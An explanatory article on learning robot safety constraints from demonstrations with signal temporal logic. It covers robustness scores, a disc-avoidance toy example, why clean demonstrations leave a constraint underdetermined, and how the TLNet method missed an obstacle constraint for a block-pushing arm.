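# Learning constraints that demonstrations rarely violate: explanations and negative examples

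## Demonstrations, constraints and temporal logic

In learning from demonstration, an expert, human or machine, performs a task, and a learning program fits a robot's behaviour to the recordings. The recordings show what the expert does but give little information about what the expert deliberately avoids. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a target without touching an obstacle, and the gripper never touches the obstacle in several hundred recorded runs. The arm may be steering around the obstacle, or the obstacle may simply be out of the way, and the recordings look much the same in both cases. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) used a simulated version of this task in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, and the formula their method fitted to the arm's behaviour left out the obstacle.

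Writing the rule down is useful even when the arm already seems to keep clear of the obstacle, because success at the task is weak evidence that the arm follows the rule. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a high success rate does not establish that the robot kept every constraint in a particular run. An arm could deliver the block in all fifty runs and still brush the obstacle in one of them. Once someone has stated the condition explicitly, a program can check each recording against it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a stronger tool, model checking, which examines all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms that they all satisfy the condition or produces one that violates it. Both kinds of check depend on how well the condition is stated. *Safe Embodied AI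 for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, warns that a planner can satisfy a constraint that is written too narrowly and still violate what the user meant.

A stated constraint can also apply in new situations. If an obstacle is moved to the other side of the table, the old recordings lose most of their value, but "do not touch the obstacle" still applies. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built their method on constraints that several tasks share, such as a self-driving car having to avoid the scene of an accident whatever its task. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, used demonstrations of a robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole to learn the constraint that the peg must stay in contact with the hole, then applied it to a tilted hole that was not in the demonstrations. Transfer sometimes fails, though. In *Learning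 Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), constraints learned from a pushing task were stricter than those learned from a task of driving to a goal, and an agent that used them on the goal task committed fewer violations but also earned less reward.

### The constrained decision problem

The *state* $s_t$ describes the robot and its surroundings at time step $t$, including the positions and speeds of the gripper, the block and the obstacle. The *action* $a_t$ is the command the robot carries out at that step. In the block-pushing simulation, the state consists of 55 numbers and the action of four. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, and usually actions, from one run. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step by how well it serves the task. A *demonstration* is a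 trajectory by an expert who does the task and respects the constraint.

The constraint enters as a second function, $c(s,a)$, which is positive exactly where the robot does something forbidden. For the obstacle, $c$ could be the required clearance minus the actual distance. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the expert's problem in this form:

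$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\ \text{ at every step } t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less. The condition must hold with probability one, which rules out any positive probability of violating it.

The words "at every step" matter because much of the literature uses a weaker condition. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) contrasts the every-step condition with the more usual one, which only bounds the cost that a policy accumulates over a run. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a constraint soft if it sets a budget for this cost that some runs may exceed as long as the average stays within it. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, an arm can knock the obstacle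 over once in a hundred runs and still satisfy the constraint. A soft constraint is therefore suitable for limiting wear on a motor, but not for protecting an obstacle that the arm must never touch. Chou and colleagues use the hard, every-step condition, under which a single bad time step makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

The *unconstrained policy*, which papers often call the "nominal policy", is the solution to the problem with the same reward but no constraint. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to find the constraint $c$ that the expert was obeying, given the expert's trajectories and usually the reward.

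### Predicates, "always" and "eventually"

If the function $c$ is a neural network, it is no easier to read than the policy. A readable alternative can be built from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about a single state, such as "the gripper touches the obstacle". In practice, most predicates compare a measurement with a threshold, such as whether two things are less than a certain distance apart. For the block-pushing task, Yuasa and colleagues defined eight predicates from the distances between gripper, block, target and obstacle, together with conditions for dropping the block or the obstacle. They included some that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance between obstacle and target, to test whether a method would discard them.

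A predicate concerns one moment, but both the task and the constraint concern a whole run. Quartey's example is a robot that carries a book to a sofa: getting there while avoiding some region is a different requirement from merely ending up there, and no condition on the final state alone can express it. Temporal logic adds the missing operators. $G$, "always" (or "globally"), requires a statement to hold at every step from now on, and $F$, "eventually" (or "finally"), requires it to hold at one step at least. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for explanations that join one clause of each kind, a task under $F$ and a constraint under $G$. For the arm, the explanation one would hope for is

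$$F(\text{block at target})\;\wedge\;G(\neg\,\text{gripper touches obstacle}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Read aloud: at some point the block is at the target, and at no point does the gripper touch the obstacle. The $F$ clause asks for slightly less than one might think. An arm that shoves the block across the target and off the far edge of the table satisfies it. To require the block to stay, one nests the operators and writes $F(G(\text{block at target}))$: from some step onward the block is always at the target.

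A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, which doesn't show how close the trajectory is to violating it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) plots two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise is enough to break the rule. Fainekos and Pappas therefore replace true or false with a number, *robustness*. If a signal has robustness $\varepsilon > 0$, every signal that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it also satisfies the formula.

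For a predicate of the form "$f(s)$ is less than $k$", robustness in a state is $k - f(s)$. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum of the two values, and "or" takes the maximum. $G$ ("always") takes the minimum over all time steps because it is a long "and" along the time axis, and $F$ ("eventually") takes the maximum because it is a long "or". *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) introduces the two operators this way, and *GradSTL* (2025), a tool for using such formulas in learning, keeps the same definitions.

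Here is the calculation for an invented three-step run. The block counts as at the target when it is less than 5 cm away, and the gripper counts as touching the obstacle when it is less than 2 cm away. The distance between gripper and obstacle could be measured between their centres, for example, so that it isn't zero when they touch.

| Step | Block to target (cm) | Gripper to obstacle (cm) | "At target": 5 − distance | "Not touching": distance − 2 |
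|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | −25 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 3 | −9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The $F$ clause takes the largest value in its column, 3, and the $G$ clause takes the smallest, 1. The score of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 1, so the run satisfies it with a margin of 1 cm, and step 1 alone determines the score. If the gripper instead passes at 1.5 cm in step 1 and nothing else changes, the $G$ clause drops to −0.5 and so does the whole formula, even though the block arrives as before.

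Since $G$ takes the minimum over time, clearance at other steps cannot make up for one touch. The score also ignores duration, so a run that touches the obstacle for one step scores the same as a run that presses on it just as hard for fifty. The minimum across clauses is a fair comparison only if the predicates share a scale. Two distances in centimetres can be compared directly, but a distance and a speed cannot. Yuasa and colleagues' 2026 method normalises each predicate by the range of values it can take.

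### A robot and a disc

The arm has too many dimensions for pencil and paper, so a smaller example will do most of the work from here on. A robot moves in the plane from $(0,0)$ to $(10,0)$ by the shortest safe path. A disc of radius 1 centred at $(5,0)$ is off limits. The reward is minus the length of the path, and the constraint function is

$$c(s) = 1 - \lVert s-(5,0)\rVert ,$$

one minus the distance to the centre, which is positive inside the disc and negative outside. In temporal logic the requirement is $F(\text{at }(10,0)) \wedge G(\neg\,\text{in disc})$, and the robustness of the $G$ clause is the smallest distance to the centre along the path, minus 1.

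The unconstrained policy drives straight ahead. Its path has length 10 and goes through the centre of the disc, where the distance is 0, so the $G$ clause scores −1. The expert drives straight to $(4.8, 0.98)$, where its path is tangent to the disc, follows the rim over the top to $(5.2, 0.98)$, and then drives straight to the goal. Each straight piece has length $\sqrt{24}\approx 4.90$ and the arc adds about 0.40, for a total of about 10.20, which is 2 per cent longer than the unconstrained path. The mirror-image path under the disc has the same length.

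The expert's path touches the rim, so the robustness of its $G$ clause is exactly 0. The soundness theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) says that a formula is satisfied when its robustness is positive and violated when it is negative, but leaves zero to convention. If the condition is $c \le 0$, the rim counts as safe. Cho and colleagues accept a formula as satisfied only if its robustness is strictly positive, and by that standard the best possible path fails. If the rim is forbidden, no best path exists, because any allowed path could be improved by cutting closer to the rim. This matters because an optimal expert with something in the way will typically end up on the constraint's boundary.

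The example also shows how a check on recorded positions can miss a violation between them. Suppose the robot drives straight through the disc but records its position only at $x = 0, 3, 7$ and $10$. Its distances to the centre at those points are 5, 2, 2 and 5. The minimum is 2, so the $G$ clause evaluates to +1 and passes comfortably, even though the robot went through the middle of the disc. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions on how fast a signal can change and how densely it is sampled under which a check on the samples carries over to the continuous motion. Simulated robots usually take small enough steps that this matters little, but it can still matter with a thin obstacle and a fast arm.

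### Two meanings of "negative"

Most methods that learn a formula from trajectories treat the task as classification. They look for a formula that is true of a set of positive trajectories and false of a set of negative ones, but papers use "negative" to mean quite different things.

In the common set-up, as Yuasa and colleagues describe it in their 2023 paper, positive means "from the target policy" and negative means "from another policy". For the block-pushing arm in 2026, they took 500 trajectories from the trained policy and 500 from a random walk, a policy that picks its actions at random. This procedure doesn't ensure that the random arm touches the obstacle, so its runs are *comparison trajectories*, which supply contrast but may or may not violate any constraint. Chou and colleagues instead look for what they call unsafe trajectories, which meet every known requirement of the task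 but break the unknown constraint. A *negative example* in the strict sense is a state or trajectory known or inferred to violate the constraint.

Some data sets mix task failures with constraint violations. In one experiment in *TLINet* (2024), a robot must reach a box and avoid an obstacle. The data set contains 1,000 successful trajectories and 1,000 in which the robot either misses the box or hits the obstacle. Every trajectory in the second group violates the formula as a whole. But a robot that stops short of the box in open space has failed only at the task, and its trajectory holds no information about the obstacle.

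The disc example shows how comparison trajectories differ from negative examples. A robot that starts at $(0,0)$ and takes a hundred steps of length 0.1 in random directions will typically end up about one unit from its start, three units short of the nearest point of the disc. This comparison trajectory violates only the $F$ clause, so "eventually reaches $(10,0)$" is enough to separate such walks from the expert's runs, and a learner can do so without a constraint on the disc. A detour through $(5,3)$ reaches the goal in about 11.66 units. It is also a comparison trajectory, from a worse policy than the expert's, but it violates nothing. The straight line through the centre is a negative example because it reaches the goal, is shorter than any of the expert's runs, and enters the disc.

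A careful expert will never demonstrate that straight line, and collecting it on a real robot means driving the robot into what it should avoid. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute such trajectories in a model of the robot's dynamics, which they learn from the safe demonstrations alone.

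## Why safe demonstrations do not determine a constraint

Suppose someone has 500 recordings of the robot driving from $(0,0)$ to $(10,0)$, all of them over the top of the disc, and doesn't know that the disc exists. The recordings fit the constraint "never enter the disc", but they also fit "never go anywhere the recordings don't go". They fit having no constraint at all if something else makes the robot prefer the upper side, such as a bonus for passing through the point $(5,1)$. If the bonus is worth more than 0.2 units of driving, the best route is two straight segments with a total length of $2\sqrt{26}\approx 10.198$. The expert that skirts the disc drives 10.201. The two routes are never more than about 0.02 apart, so a little measurement noise makes their recordings indistinguishable.

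The three accounts disagree only about trajectories that nobody has recorded:

| Account | Recorded route over the top | Mirror-image route underneath | Straight line through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the disc | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Avoid everything never visited | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| No constraint, bonus at $(5,1)$ | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Many other constraints also fit, such as a disc of half the size or a wall somewhere below the $x$-axis. A thousand more recordings of the same route would not rule out any of them.

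Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, determine which states can be guaranteed safe or unsafe from the data. They assume a shape for the forbidden region, such as a box, and consider every box compatible with the data. A state is guaranteed safe if it lies outside all of these boxes, guaranteed unsafe if it lies inside all of them, and "unsure" otherwise. Their data include trajectories inferred to be unsafe. Without those, no state could be guaranteed unsafe, because the box could always lie somewhere the demonstrations never reach. Even with them, the data cannot give a guaranteed upper limit on the number of boxes that make up the constraint, because the demonstrations may never encounter some part of it.

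### Active constraints, idle constraints and coincidences

The disc at $(5,0)$ bends the path and makes it 0.20 units longer, so anyone who knows that the robot minimises distance can tell that something is causing the detour.

Suppose a second disc of radius 1, centered at $(5,6)$, is also forbidden. The expert's route stays 4 units clear of it, and the shortest path is the same with or without it, so this idle constraint leaves no trace in the recordings. An idle constraint can become active when the surroundings change. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) shows this in a simulation where a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. On one floor plan, the most efficient route passes the coffee machine before the goal anyway, and from a demonstration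 there the method learned everything except that the coffee machine must come before the goal. On another floor plan, the robot has to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With a demonstration from each floor plan, the method recovered the complete rule.

Some regularities in demonstrations are not constraints. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues simulated two guards on a 10-by-10 grid for 1,000 time steps. Intruders appeared at eight possible locations, at most two at a time, and each guard moved toward the intruder closest to it. From the recordings, the program found that the guards always stayed at least 4.998 apart. The guards followed no rule about distance, although the result looks like a safety distance. Jha and colleagues attribute it to the move-to-the-closest policy together with the limit of two intruders. Building the 4.998 minimum into a new pair of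 guards would stop them from coming closer together, which nobody meant to forbid.

### What a clean record bounds

It is tempting to think that enough clean runs settle the matter. Let $p$ be the probability that a run violates some condition. If the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

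$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.00$. Yuasa and colleagues took 500 runs from their trained arm. If none of those runs touches the obstacle, the limit is 0.6 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for assessing the reliability of learned policies, uses the same formula with an adjustable confidence level. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Its example is a simulated walking robot, but the 45 would be the same for any task.

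*Missing data as data* credits the $3/n$ rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and cautions that a count of zero does not prove that something doesn't exist. The rule is also standard in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the same warning about side effects that no trial patient had. No finite number of clean runs can establish the zero violation probability that a hard constraint requires, and even bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million clean runs.

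The runs also have to be independent and to come from the conditions of interest. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic and every run starts from the same state, then 500 runs are identical, so $n$ is 1 and the limit is 95 per cent. If someone moves the obstacle, the earlier runs no longer count towards $n$.

Even if the runs are fine, the bound only describes how often this demonstrator does something. All 500 routes go over the top of the disc, so with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.6 per cent of such runs enter the disc. The same bound applies to passing underneath it, which is allowed and exactly as short, to entering the forbidden disc at $(5,6)$, and to crossing a patch of ordinary floor next to that disc. Any place that none of the 500 runs enters gets this bound, whether or not it is forbidden. Zero visits to a place are evidence of a prohibition only when compared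 with an estimate of how often a robot without the constraint would have gone there.

### Learning from positive examples only

The same problem is even clearer when a program searches for a formula. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, observe that the very short formula "true" classifies all positive examples correctly. It holds for every possible run, so it is useless as an explanation.

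E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that the difficulty is not just a bad choice of formula. In Gold's setting, a *language* is a set of strings. For a robot, a string is the sequence of states in one run, and the language is the set of runs that the rule allows. A learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess after that. Gold proved that if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner succeeds on all of them from positive examples alone.

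Suppose we show a learner the same string from an infinite language over and over. Eventually it has to guess that the language contains only that string, because that may be true. We then add a second string and repeat both until the learner guesses "only these two", then add a third, and so on. The learner never stops changing its guess, even though it is receiving a valid presentation of the infinite language. A learner that guesses the infinite language early avoids this, but it fails if the true language is one of the finite ones, because no positive example can contradict a guess that allows too much. A single negative example can contradict such a guess, so if the learner also receives the strings outside the language, labelled as such, it can work through a list of candidates and keep the first that fits everything so far.

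The theorem relies on the candidates including all the finite languages as well as an infinite one. With fewer candidates the problem can become easy. Suppose the learner knows that the forbidden region is a disc around $(5,0)$ with a radius of 1, 2 or 3. It can then always guess the largest disc that no recording has entered. One run along the rim of the true disc rules out anything larger, and the guess never changes again. Whether a method can learn a constraint from safe demonstrations therefore depends heavily on the shapes or formula templates it allows.

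In another respect, robot data are worse than the data Gold's learner gets. That learner eventually sees every permitted string, whereas an expert that minimises distance never demonstrates the detour through $(5,3)$, however many recordings one makes. Results are more hopeful when examples arrive at random. As Jha and colleagues recount, Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can converge on certain probabilistic grammars from positive examples drawn according to the grammar's own probabilities, and Angluin later extended this to formal languages in general. Random drawing helps because if a candidate grammar gives a string positive probability and the string keeps failing to appear, the evidence against that grammar grows. But such a learner converges on the set of things the demonstrator does. If the expert never drives under the disc, the learned language excludes the route underneath,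 whether or not that route is permitted.

### Tight formulas and small languages

Practical methods add a preference so that they don't return the trivial formula "true". Maximising robustness doesn't work as this preference because it favours weaker formulas. If a quantity $x$ stays above 0 in all recordings, then $G(x>-100)$ has a robustness 100 higher than $G(x>0)$. Jha and colleagues therefore look for the *tightest* formula. The user supplies a template with blanks, and the program fills them in so that the formula holds on every recording but a slight change to the numbers would make it fail on at least one.

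To do this they replace the robustness $r$ of a predicate with a score that peaks just inside the boundary:

$$\theta(r)=\frac{1}{r+e^{-\beta r}}-e^{-r}.$$

With the parameter $\beta$ set to 20, the score is negative for a violated predicate, 0 at $r=0$ and about 4.1 at $r=0.15$, then falls to 0.1 at $r=10$. A larger $\beta$ moves the peak closer to the boundary. The score is smooth, so the program can follow its slope to the best values, which made it 30 to 100 times faster than a search that didn't use slopes. The original version fills in only the numbers in the formula. A later version, described in *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019), also builds the formula's structure step by step.

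On the disc this works well. With the template "always at least $\alpha$ away from $(5,0)$", the tightest value is $\alpha=1$, the true radius, because the expert drives along the rim. If the template is centred on the idle disc at $(5,6)$ instead, the tightest formula forbids a disc of radius 5, because the recordings come no closer than that, but the real disc has radius 1. If it is centred on empty floor at $(5,-3)$, the tightest formula forbids a disc of radius 3.94. Choosing the tightest value gives a boundary around whichever centre the user picks, and whether that boundary is a constraint depends on the template.

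Jha and colleagues also applied the method to 221 seconds of real driving data from a car in California. One of the learned formulas caps the speed at 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. They suggest that one could extract such relations from good manual driving and then enforce them on autonomous cars. But 22.01 is close to the highest speed that one driver happened to reach in such a turn. If the maximum speed in turns varies from drive to drive and the drives are interchangeable, the chance that the next drive exceeds the maximum of $n$ recorded drives is $1/(n+1)$, or one half after a single drive. A lawful drive will therefore often break a tight bound learned from only a few drives.

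Roy and colleagues, building on work by Avellaneda and Petrenko, instead prefer the formula that allows the fewest runs. On its own, this preference would lead to "avoid everything never visited", so they also limit the formula's size, measured by its number of distinct subformulas. The chosen formula must hold on all positive examples and stay within the limit, and no other formula that does both may allow strictly fewer runs. One of their algorithms starts from "true" and keeps looking for a more restrictive formula until none is left. In the process it generates what they call negative examples, strings that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. These are used only to guide the search, and nobody has established that they break a rule of the real system.

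Several formulas can meet these conditions, and the algorithm returns one of them. In the disc world, $G(\neg\,\text{in disc})$ and $G(y\ge 0)$ both fit the recordings. The first allows the route underneath the disc and the second allows the straight line through its centre, so neither is more restrictive than the other. With "in disc" and "$y\ge 0$" as the basic predicates, the formulas have sizes 3 and 2. A size limit of 5 also permits $G(\neg\,\text{in disc}\wedge y\ge 0)$, which fits the recordings equally well and is more restrictive than either. A higher limit therefore doesn't bring the learner closer to the true rule here, because it lets the coincidental condition $y\ge 0$ into the constraint alongside the
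true one.

Roy and colleagues tested their algorithms on twelve common patterns in temporal logic, with 10,000 positive examples for each. The better algorithm returned a formula at least as restrictive as the true one in five of the twelve cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed something that the true one forbids, which is dangerous for a safety constraint. This may be partly because, to save time, they capped the length of the strings that the better algorithm considers, which removed its guarantee. They also learned from simulated drone data that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This describes how the drone flies, but the data do not show whether anything forbids it to fly otherwise.

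### A goal-directed robot that tightness gets wrong

Chou and colleagues raised a more specific objection to tightness in 2020. In their toy problem, a robot must pass through a certain box while taking the shortest path to a goal, and the task is to infer the box's position from the robot's detour. They ran the TeLEx program several times and got a different box each time. All were tight, and the tightness score gives no basis for picking the true one. Their own method, which assumes the robot is trying to keep its path short, recovered the true box.

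For example, suppose there is no disc and the robot must visit a box that extends from $x=4$ to $x=6$ and from $y=1$ to $y=3$. The shortest route from $(0,0)$ to $(10,0)$ touches the lower edge at $(5,1)$ and has a length of 10.20. This recorded route also touches the corner $(2,0.4)$ of a rival box that extends from $x=1$ to $x=2$ and from $y=0.4$ to $y=1.4$. "Eventually in the box" is therefore true with a robustness of exactly 0 for both boxes, the tightest possible fit. But a robot that only had to touch the rival box would head straight for the goal from that corner and drive 10.05 units in total, with no reason to continue up to $(5,1)$. If the robot minimises distance, the lower edge of the true box must lie at $y=1$ and the box must extend over $x=5$, but a single recording still leaves its width and height open.

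The assumption about the robot's aims also keeps the method from learning some coincidences as constraints. In another experiment by Chou and colleagues, two human demonstrations in virtual reality showed a robot arm how to fill a cup and deliver it. Both happened to pass through a region where the arm could have handed over the cup, though the task did not require going there. The learned formula leaves the region out. The researchers say this is because the search tries short formulas first, and because passing through the region does not set back the robot's aims and so needs no explanation. By the same logic, though, the method overlooks any real constraint that the robot can obey without setting back its aims, as it did with the order of coffee machine and goal.

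Even a detour that makes a path less efficient can be explained as either visiting one place or avoiding another, as the bonus at $(5,1)$ showed. Chou and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. After one demonstration, the learned formula swapped the building and one of the regions. With two or more demonstrations, the formula was correct.

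How much the assumption helps depends on how efficient the demonstrator is. Chou and colleagues allow for inefficiency with a number $\delta$. A trajectory counts as a violation only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. They used a $\delta$ of 0.7 for the human demonstrations with the cup. The expert's detour around the disc is only 2 per cent longer than the straight line, so if the expert's path may be 3 per cent longer than necessary, the detour is not evidence of a constraint.

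### Other information that breaks the tie

Someone who has the policy, rather than just recordings of it, can test it in places that no demonstration reached. For example, the robot could start at $(5,5)$ with its goal at $(5,-5)$. If it is avoiding the disc, it will drive around it. If it is seeking the bonus at $(5,1)$, it will collect the bonus and continue straight through the centre. This test works only if the policy still behaves sensibly in situations unlike those it was trained in.

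Trajectories that break the constraint would help because, as Gold's argument suggests, they can rule out a guess that allows too much. Chou and colleagues note in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that demonstrating such trajectories can be unsafe. The alternative is to generate them in simulation, which their 2019 method does by sampling trajectories that meet the known requirements at a lower cost than the demonstration.

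A negative example doesn't always determine the constraint either, and a person may then have to specify more about it. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the positive example, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative example, it goes from B into R and never leaves. One formula that separates the two examples requires the robot to start in A and be in B from then on. This formula doesn't include R, and it imposes a starting point that the developer never asked for. The paper's tool lets the developer require that the formula include R or have the form "always …", and then searches only formulas that meet the requirement. More recordings may not remove the need for such an instruction. In another of the paper's examples, a learner explains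 a computer program's run by the step at which it begins. Every possible run begins with that step, so further runs may never rule out that explanation.

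## How an explanation can miss an obstacle

Yuasa and colleagues trained the block-pushing arm not to disturb the obstacle, but the formula they fitted to it in 2026 left the obstacle out. Their method, TLNet, is a neural network whose weights translate directly into a temporal-logic formula, so one can trace the data through the network to find where information about the obstacle could have been lost.

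### From trajectories to a formula

TLNet treats explanation as classification, whereas an earlier method by Yuasa and colleagues searches through candidate formulas. TLNet labels the policy's 500 trajectories $+1$ and the 500 random-walk trajectories $-1$, trains on 80 per cent of them and measures accuracy on the rest. It also adds the negation of each predicate, so the arm's eight predicates give sixteen conditions from which to build an explanation.

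Every formula has the same outline:

$$0.5\,F[\,\ldots\,]\;\wedge\;0.5\,G[\,\ldots\,].$$

The $F$ clause is meant for the task and the $G$ clause for the constraint, and the fixed factors of 0.5 make them count equally. Each clause can hold several groups of conditions inside its brackets, with "or" between the conditions in a group and "and" between the groups. Each condition has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights in a clause add up to 1. A condition with weight 0 has no effect. With eight predicates, each clause has up to eight groups of sixteen conditions, so the two clauses start training with as many as 256 weights.

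To score a trajectory, TLNet calculates a robustness value for each condition at each time step, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It then combines these values, but not with the exact minimum and maximum. For "always", it takes an average that leans towards the low values:

$$\frac{\sum_t r_t\,e^{-r_t/\sigma}}{\sum_t e^{-r_t/\sigma}},$$

where $r_t$ is the value at step $t$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0 this becomes the minimum, and for very large $\sigma$ it becomes the ordinary mean. "Eventually" uses the same expression without the minus signs in the exponents, so it leans towards the high values. "And" and "or" work in the same way, with the learned weights included. Yuasa and colleagues found that a smaller $\sigma$ comes closer to the true minimum and maximum but can make training unstable, while a value that is too large can produce nonsensical explanations. They set it to 0.5.

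Training minimises the loss $e^{-\zeta\, l\, r}$, summed over trajectories, where $l$ is the label, $r$ is the score of the whole formula and $\zeta$ is 1. A run of the trained policy with a score of 0.8 contributes $e^{-0.8}\approx 0.45$, and a random run with the same score contributes $e^{0.8}\approx 2.23$. The loss therefore falls when the policy's runs score high and the random runs score low.

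Three further steps keep the formula short. Before training, a filter removes predicates that behave alike in both sets of trajectories. For each predicate, it calculates the shares of trajectories in which the predicate is always true, only sometimes true, and never true. It does this separately for the policy's runs and the random runs, which gives two lists of three numbers. If the cosine similarity of the two lists is at least 0.99, the filter removes the predicate and its negation, and no later step can restore them.

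During training, two penalties discourage repetition. One grows when the same predicate has weight in both the $F$ and the $G$ clause, and the other grows when two groups within a clause share conditions. After training, TLNet prunes by deleting the smallest remaining weight, rescaling the others and training again. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds for the arm, but stops early if either clause is down to a single condition, so that neither ends up empty. TLNet therefore gives a constraint even for a policy that has none.

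### What TLNet found

Yuasa and colleagues tested TLNet in three simulated environments. The first is capture-the-flag on a grid, in which a blue and a red agent each try to take the other's flag. When they are next to each other, the one defending its own territory eliminates the other with 75 per cent probability. The researchers trained blue policies against four kinds of red opponent, and a fifth policy without the reward for eliminating red. The second, Fetch Push, is the task with the arm and the block. In the third, Robot Navigation, a robot has to reach a goal while a chaser moves at a fixed speed. There are also hazards and a vase, but the robot is not penalised for touching them.

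For each policy, they trained TLNet ten times from different random starting weights. The table gives the most frequent formula, with the learned weights in brackets where a clause has more than one condition.

| Policy | Eventually | Always | Share of the ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag game, red goes for the flag | blue at red flag | blue at red flag (0.30) or red not at blue flag (0.70) | 60% | 0.95 |
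| Flag game, red hunts blue | blue at red flag | blue at red flag (0.33) or blue not near red (0.67) | 70% | 0.94 |
| Flag game, red patrols | blue at red flag | blue at red flag (0.52) or red not in blue territory (0.48) | 70% | 0.95 |
| Flag game, red mixes hunting and capturing | blue at red flag | blue at red flag (0.44) or red not at blue flag (0.56) | 60% | 0.87 |
| Flag game, red goes for the flag, no reward for eliminating it | blue at red flag | blue at red flag (0.31) or red not at blue flag (0.69) | 80% | 0.95 |
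| Fetch Push | block at target | gripper touches block (0.41) or block at target (0.59) | 100% | 0.99 |
| Robot Navigation | robot at goal | robot does not touch chaser | 70% | 0.97 |

The task clause is right in all seven cases. Yuasa and colleagues interpret the weights in the flag game as priorities. Keeping red away from the flag has a weight of 0.70 when red always goes for it, compared with 0.56 when red divides its efforts. Removing the reward for eliminating red hardly changes the weights, and they argue that this is correct because blue still has to stop red to win. The task also appears in the constraint clauses, which they attribute to fixing each clause's weight at 0.5. With those weights fixed, TLNet can represent the task as more important than the constraint only by including part of the task in the constraint.

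For the arm, they had expected the constraint to include "the gripper does not touch the obstacle". TLNet left this out in all ten runs, and they suggest that the sampled data probably contained too few contacts between gripper and obstacle. TLNet did give the clause "always, the gripper touches the block or the block is at the target". They count this as part of the expected constraint, but it mostly describes progress on the task. Taken literally, the arm violates it at the first step of every run, unless the gripper starts out touching the block or the block starts at the target.

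TLNet did recover the constraint in Robot Navigation, where seven of the ten runs produced a formula that requires the robot never to touch the chaser. This is probably because the chaser pursues the robot, so a robot that moves at random is often caught, and its trajectories then differ from the trained robot's in whether it touches the chaser. The obstacle on the table stays still, so an arm that moves at random touches it only by accident.

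### Good scores for an incomplete explanation

Besides accuracy, Yuasa and colleagues rate explanations by three measures of their own, each an average over the two expected clauses.

*Conciseness* is $1/m$ for a clause with $m$ predicates, and 0 for a missing clause. The arm's formula has one predicate in its $F$ clause and two in its $G$ clause, so by this definition it should score $(1+\tfrac12)/2=0.75$. The published score is 0.42, which matches $1/(m+1)$ instead. The published score of 0.25 for formulas with a single one-predicate clause also matches $1/(m+1)$, so the published scores seem to come from a slightly different definition than the printed one.

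*Consistency* measures agreement between training runs. It is calculated for each clause by dividing the share of runs that produced the most common version by the number of different versions, ignoring the weights. All ten runs on the arm produced the same two clauses, so its consistency is 1.00. Robot Navigation scores 0.68, which fits a task clause that was the same in all ten runs and a constraint clause that came in two versions, seven runs to three, since $(1+0.7/2)/2=0.675$.

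The *strictness* of a clause is $1/(P-C+D)$, where $P$ is the number of predicates that could appear, $C$ the number of "ands" and $D$ the number of "ors". The score rises with each "and", which excludes more behaviour, and falls with each "or", which allows more. With six possible predicates, a clause with one "and" and one "or" scores $1/6$. The arm's formula scores 0.11.

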